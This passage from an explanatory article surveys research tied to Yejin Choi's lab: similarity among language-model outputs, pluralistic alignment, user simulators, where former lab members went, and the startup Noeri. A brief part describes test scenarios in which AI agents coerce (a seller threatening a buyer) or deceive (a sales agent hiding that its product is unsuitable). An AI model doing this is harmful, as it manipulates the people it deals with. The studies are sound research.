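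To measure sameness, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score, with 1 for a perfect match. The main results were:

- **Within a model:** The average similarity between a model's 50 answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.
- **Between models:** The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.
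- **Mixing:** Among the 50 most similar answers to a question, about eight different models appeared on average.

Some matches were word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a page about wealth and success, though this is less surprising because both come from Alibaba. In the paper's best-known example, the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main groups of answers, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

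The team also asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and each of 500 pairs of answers. Automated judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed with one another. Developers use such judges in training, and the judges may reward one answer over another that people like just as much.

The main challenge came from researchers at Stanford, where Choi now works. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models. They found one dominant metaphor, the river, in 90.2% of the answers, and many rare ones, including a thief (4.5%) and weaving (3.3%). This corrects the claim about two groups, but the models still look very similar.

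Their objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang's team had compared its scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which are only about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

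People have also called time a river since antiquity, and nobody has yet compared the models' answers with theirs. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

The two teams also differed over the remedy. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer's team quotes called for solutions in training, after a sampling method meant to add variety had failed. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that prompts can help. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so prompting looks like a partial fix. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* is softer, calling training one part of a broader approach and describing the unrelated answers as "not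 a matched baseline".

Jiang and colleagues did not establish what causes the repetition. Alignment training is probably one cause. An earlier experiment by Robert Kirk and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of outputs compared with simpler training. Shared training data could explain some of the similarity between different companies' models.

### Uptake, and who decides what is reasonable

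Other researchers soon adopted the three kinds of pluralism as a shared vocabulary. The 2026 review mentioned above uses them to sort existing methods, placing personalisation under steerable pluralism and opinion surveys under distributional pluralism. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats the three definitions with few changes.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the Overton kind of pluralism by training a single small model to present several perspectives. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system by Shangbin Feng, Sorensen, Choi and others, needed a main model, a set of models for different communities and another model to summarise their views.

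*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organisations and finds that a model could reach the decisions an organisation wants without following its policy. In one area of decision-making, models were about equally accurate even though they differed widely in how closely their reasoning followed the policy. The *Roadmap* calls for a model that reflects a perspective faithfully, but testing only its final answers cannot show whether it does.

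A more serious problem with Overton pluralism is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* describes the range as "socially acceptable viewpoints", which is a different standard. For example, many people once considered smoking in enclosed public places normal, and a model that followed social acceptance would have defended it. If developers use their own judgment instead, a company decides which opinions millions of users see. Delphi's critics had worried that people would mistake an average opinion for ethics, and a list of approved opinions could mislead people in much the same way.

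The best reply is that every system excludes some views. A model that sets out several views excludes fewer than one that gives a single answer, which leaves out all the others, usually with no notice to the user. Outsiders can also more easily see what is missing and complain. This is a good reason to prefer Overton pluralism to a single averaged answer, but it does not help a developer decide a borderline case, such as whether a reply about vaccines should include the view that they do more harm than good.

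The other two kinds have the same problem. A distributional model needs no list of reasonable views, but someone has to choose the population, and the answers to the question about meat would be very different in India and Argentina. With a steerable model, the user picks the perspective, but the developer still has to decide which ones to refuse.

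## Where the researchers went and what they work on now

According to Choi's March 2026 list, 18 of her 24 former postdocs became professors, compared with seven of her 20 former doctoral students. The seven include Ritwik Banerjee, who has a research post at Stony Brook. Sydney Levine, whom Choi lists separately as a former research scientist, became an assistant professor at New York University.

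Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh hired Sap and three of Choi's former postdocs, Yonatan Bisk, Sean Welleck and Niloofar Mireshghallah. West and Vered Shwartz, another former postdoc, went to the University of British Columbia. Others went to MIT, Berkeley, KAIST in South Korea and the University of Cape Town. Ten of the 13 doctoral students without professorships joined companies, including Google, Apple and IBM. Of the other three, Choi lists Forbes as "Wandering around the world", one had not settled on a job, and one went to AI2.

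Choi's older UW page, from late 2024, lets readers see who left the lab in between. The table gives the number who became professors.

| | Already listed in late 2024 | Added by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Former postdocs | 14 of 18 | 4 of 6 |
| Former doctoral students | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

Three of the five students went to AI companies, though five students are too few to prove a trend. Taylor Sorensen went to Humans&, Anas Awadalla to Anthropic and Jiacheng Liu to xAI. Humans& and xAI did not exist when Sap finished his doctorate in 2021.

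Selection probably explains most of the postdocs' better record. People usually take a postdoc because they want to become professors, and they arrive with a doctorate from somewhere else. Chan Park, for example, trained at CMU under Yulia Tsvetkov before she worked with Choi, according to UT Austin's *Chan Park*. Choi may have been very good at choosing postdocs, and working in her lab may have helped them get hired, but the 18 professorships are weak evidence of what she taught them. Without figures from comparable labs, it is hard to tell whether 18 of 24 is unusual.

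The list also may not show where people work now, because it gives the next job each person accepted, which they may not have started. Park, for example, spent a year at Microsoft Research before her professorship began in autumn 2026. The list also leaves out Holtzman, Bhagavatula and Hwang, who were among those who contributed most to the work on common sense and norms.

### Sap and the social skills of AI agents

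Maarten Sap is an assistant professor at CMU and works part-time at AI2, according to a page about him from Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders. In an April 2026 copy of his home page, Sap also describes himself as AI2's AI safety lead. Of the well-known former students, he has stayed closest to Mosaic's interests. ATOMIC recorded why people act and how others react, and his group at CMU now studies whether AI systems can handle these motives and reactions in conversation.

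Its best-known tool is *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), an environment for role-played social situations. The program picks a setting and two characters and gives each character a private goal. In an invented example, one wants at least $50 for a lamp while the other hopes to pay $30. Language models or people play the characters, and a set of scores measures how well each did.

SOTOPIA gives seven scores. Reaching the goal earns up to 10 points, while breaking a social rule or the law can take away up to 10, so a seller who gets $50 by threatening the buyer doesn't do well overall. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls SOTOPIA the most authoritative benchmark in its field and lists three other projects that tested their methods only on SOTOPIA. That is a sign of success, but any flaw in the benchmark affects all of them.

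One possible flaw is that simulated people may not behave like real ones. Sap's group tested this in a different setting, customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers of an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes information in a database, and a program then checks whether the final database is correct.

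The team replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online and left the agent unchanged. Each person received a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and rated the agent afterwards. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could compare the groups with each other as well as with 31 simulators.

They combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four of these compare habits of conversation, using this formula, where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one:

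score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

If people use a polite word in 20% of their messages and a simulator does so in 60%, the score is 100 × 40 ÷ 80, or 50. A simulator that matched the human rate would score 100.

The fifth measure compares how often the agent succeeded with each kind of customer, on tasks grouped by difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings customers gave the agent. The index is the plain average of all six measures. In the table, the column for people shows how closely the human groups matched one another. Among the simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index.

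| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and length | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to the agent's mistakes | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

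The simulators were too cooperative. A real customer might write "I need to change my flight" and wait for a question, but simulators tended to give all the details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. They also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were too high by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall ratings by 18%.

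Zhou and colleagues concluded that simulators create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. The table suggests that this is a smaller problem than the difference in style. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, while the human groups differed from one another by 8.1. A well-chosen simulator could therefore give a developer a fairly good estimate of how often an agent finishes the job, but it could not show whether customers will like the agent.

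The program's database check doesn't help much with that either, because its results had little relation to how people rated the conversations. For example, if an agent correctly explains that company policy forbids a refund, a pass or fail result cannot distinguish this from other outcomes that leave the database unchanged.

The people in the study were also acting, since none of them had really missed a flight. Someone who had would probably be angrier and less patient, so the true gap may be larger. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in the table, but it isn't safe to assume they have closed the gap. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, stronger models were not reliably better at imitating customers, and four models that other researchers had trained specifically for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

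These results matter for SOTOPIA, which often uses language models as both the characters and the judge. A second study co-authored by Sap, *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested the platform more directly. The researchers ran 2,000 simulated conversations on a version of SOTOPIA and then put 290 people in the same situations. Some bargained with an AI hiring manager over salary and start date. Others dealt with an AI that had a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent that knew its product was unsuitable.

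In the simulations, the user's personality strongly influenced the outcome. With real people, the AI's own traits mattered more, especially whether it showed some of its reasoning. This again suggests that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, but part of the difference may come from who took part. The researchers could give simulated users any personality, while 265 of the 290 real participants scored high on agreeableness. One scenario had only two people who scored low, far too few to show how disagreeable people behave. Extraversion was more evenly split, with 118 high and 172 low, so the comparison is fairer for that trait.

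Choi was not an author of either 2026 study, but both involved people from her old network. Welleck, her former postdoc, worked on the τ-bench study, and its joint first author Xuhui Zhou had written a paper with Sap and Choi in 2021. The subject also comes from Mosaic, but the method has changed. HellaSwag and WinoGrande tested whether a model could pick the right answer to a fixed question, whereas Sap's group studies whole conversations, in which the other person's reply depends on what the model just wrote.

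### Bosselut, West and the others

Antoine Bosselut, who led COMET, went to EPFL, a Swiss technical university. His later projects include Apertus, an open language model that works in many languages, and INCLUDE, a multilingual benchmark. This is a bigger change of direction than Sap's. ATOMIC and COMET dealt with everyday knowledge in English, and a system that correctly predicts how Americans respond to a compliment may be wrong about people elsewhere. Bosselut is still interested in what knowledge models contain, but he has moved from building a store of common sense to building and testing whole models for people the earlier work mostly left out.

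Peter West went to British Columbia after a year at Stanford. The title of his paper *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* states its main finding. A base model is a language model before instruction tuning. The result fits the calibration results in *Spectrum Tuning* and continues the work on pluralistic alignment from another angle. If assistant training makes a model favour one answer, the model will be bad both at picking random numbers and at reflecting a divided population.

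Liwei Jiang led *Artificial Hivemind* as Choi's doctoral student, and Sap co-wrote it. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Sorensen, who led the *Roadmap*, has moved to a company, Humans&, and it is too early to tell whether he will keep working on pluralism there.

At UW, Rowan Zellers wrote tests that the best language models failed. He then joined companies that build such models, first OpenAI and then, reportedly, Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded.

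Former members have left little testimony about Choi as a teacher. Liu writes on an old version of his home page that he was "fortunate" to have Choi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi as advisers, which shows that Hajishirzi formally supervised him and was not just a frequent co-author. Holtzman's thanks in his thesis are more informative because he names things he learned. But people rarely criticise a mentor in acknowledgements, so neither account is strong evidence.

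### Noeri

Choi has moved on from commonsense reasoning as well. In March 2026, her page listed her research interests as AI for science, pluralistic alignment, and new ways of training and running models. It did not list commonsense reasoning, which had two entries on her earlier UW page.

On 16 November 2026, Choi and Carlos Guestrin, a Stanford professor who co-created the widely used machine learning tool XGBoost, launched the company Noeri, which they run as joint chief executives. According to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the $110 million investment, and NVIDIA, where Choi used to work, also took part. Noeri did not disclose its valuation.

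At least four of the 17 people Noeri names as its founding team, besides the two chief executives, come from Choi's lab. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a former postdoc, is now a professor at the University of California San Diego. In March, Jaehun Jung and Ximing Lu were still doctoral students in the lab, and Pan Lu was a postdoc there whom Choi and James Zou advised jointly.

A fifth may be Choi's former student Jiacheng Liu. Someone of that name is on the team, but Choi's list showed her former student going to xAI only eight months earlier. He is probably the same person, because he had written papers with both Pan Lu and Ximing Lu. But the name is common, and neither Noeri's team list nor the former student's old home page confirms the match.

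In Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, Choi and Guestrin imagine AI "in countless forms, built and owned by those who know their problems best". They argue that the alternative is one superintelligence that belongs to a few people and spreads its blind spots to everyone. They also make a business case in their vision statement, quoted in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems* (Wheatley, 2026). They think a central AI provider is much like a consultant who also advises all of a company's competitors and can change the terms at any time, and no company would rely solely on such a consultant.

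A company that already uses AI for a task, such as answering customers, connects Noeri's system to its data and working methods. The system then looks for improvements. It might rewrite the instructions, add a tool, give an easy step to a cheaper model or train a new model for one part of the job. Although Noeri advertises "self-improving" AI, the system provides an explanation for each change and a person decides whether to accept it, much as programmers review each other's code. Customers keep ownership of their data and what they build.

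Choi told Bloomberg that the idea came partly from a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford that wanted to spend less on OpenAI's models. She and Guestrin trained a small model to make good use of older OpenAI models, and she said the combination beat the newer GPT-5 on the team's work. As in West's distillation result, the small model won on a narrow task. The Stanford example is also only one team's experience, reported by Choi, who has a product to sell, and GPT-5 is no longer close to the best model available.

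In 2018 Choi complained that machine learning produced specialised systems that could not share knowledge. She now sells specialised systems, which is consistent with that complaint because general models now supply the shared knowledge that was missing then, and Noeri's customers can build on it.

The meaning of "plural" has changed more. In the *Roadmap*, pluralism was about people whose values differ. At Noeri, it is mostly about many companies each owning an AI that suits its business. The *Roadmap*'s steerable pluralism comes closest to this, since a hospital and a bank could each have a system that follows its own policies. But the company that pays decides what counts as an improvement, and its customers or employees may disagree. Noeri measures progress on each client's own work rather than on public benchmarks. That makes sense for the client, but it leaves outsiders with much less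 to examine than Mosaic's published datasets did.

Separate ownership may not produce much variety either. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models from different companies often give similar answers. If Noeri's clients adapt the same few general models, they could own hundreds of systems that share many of the same blind spots. Training on each client's data might make the systems differ more, and the methods Jiang's team used would be a reasonable way to test that.
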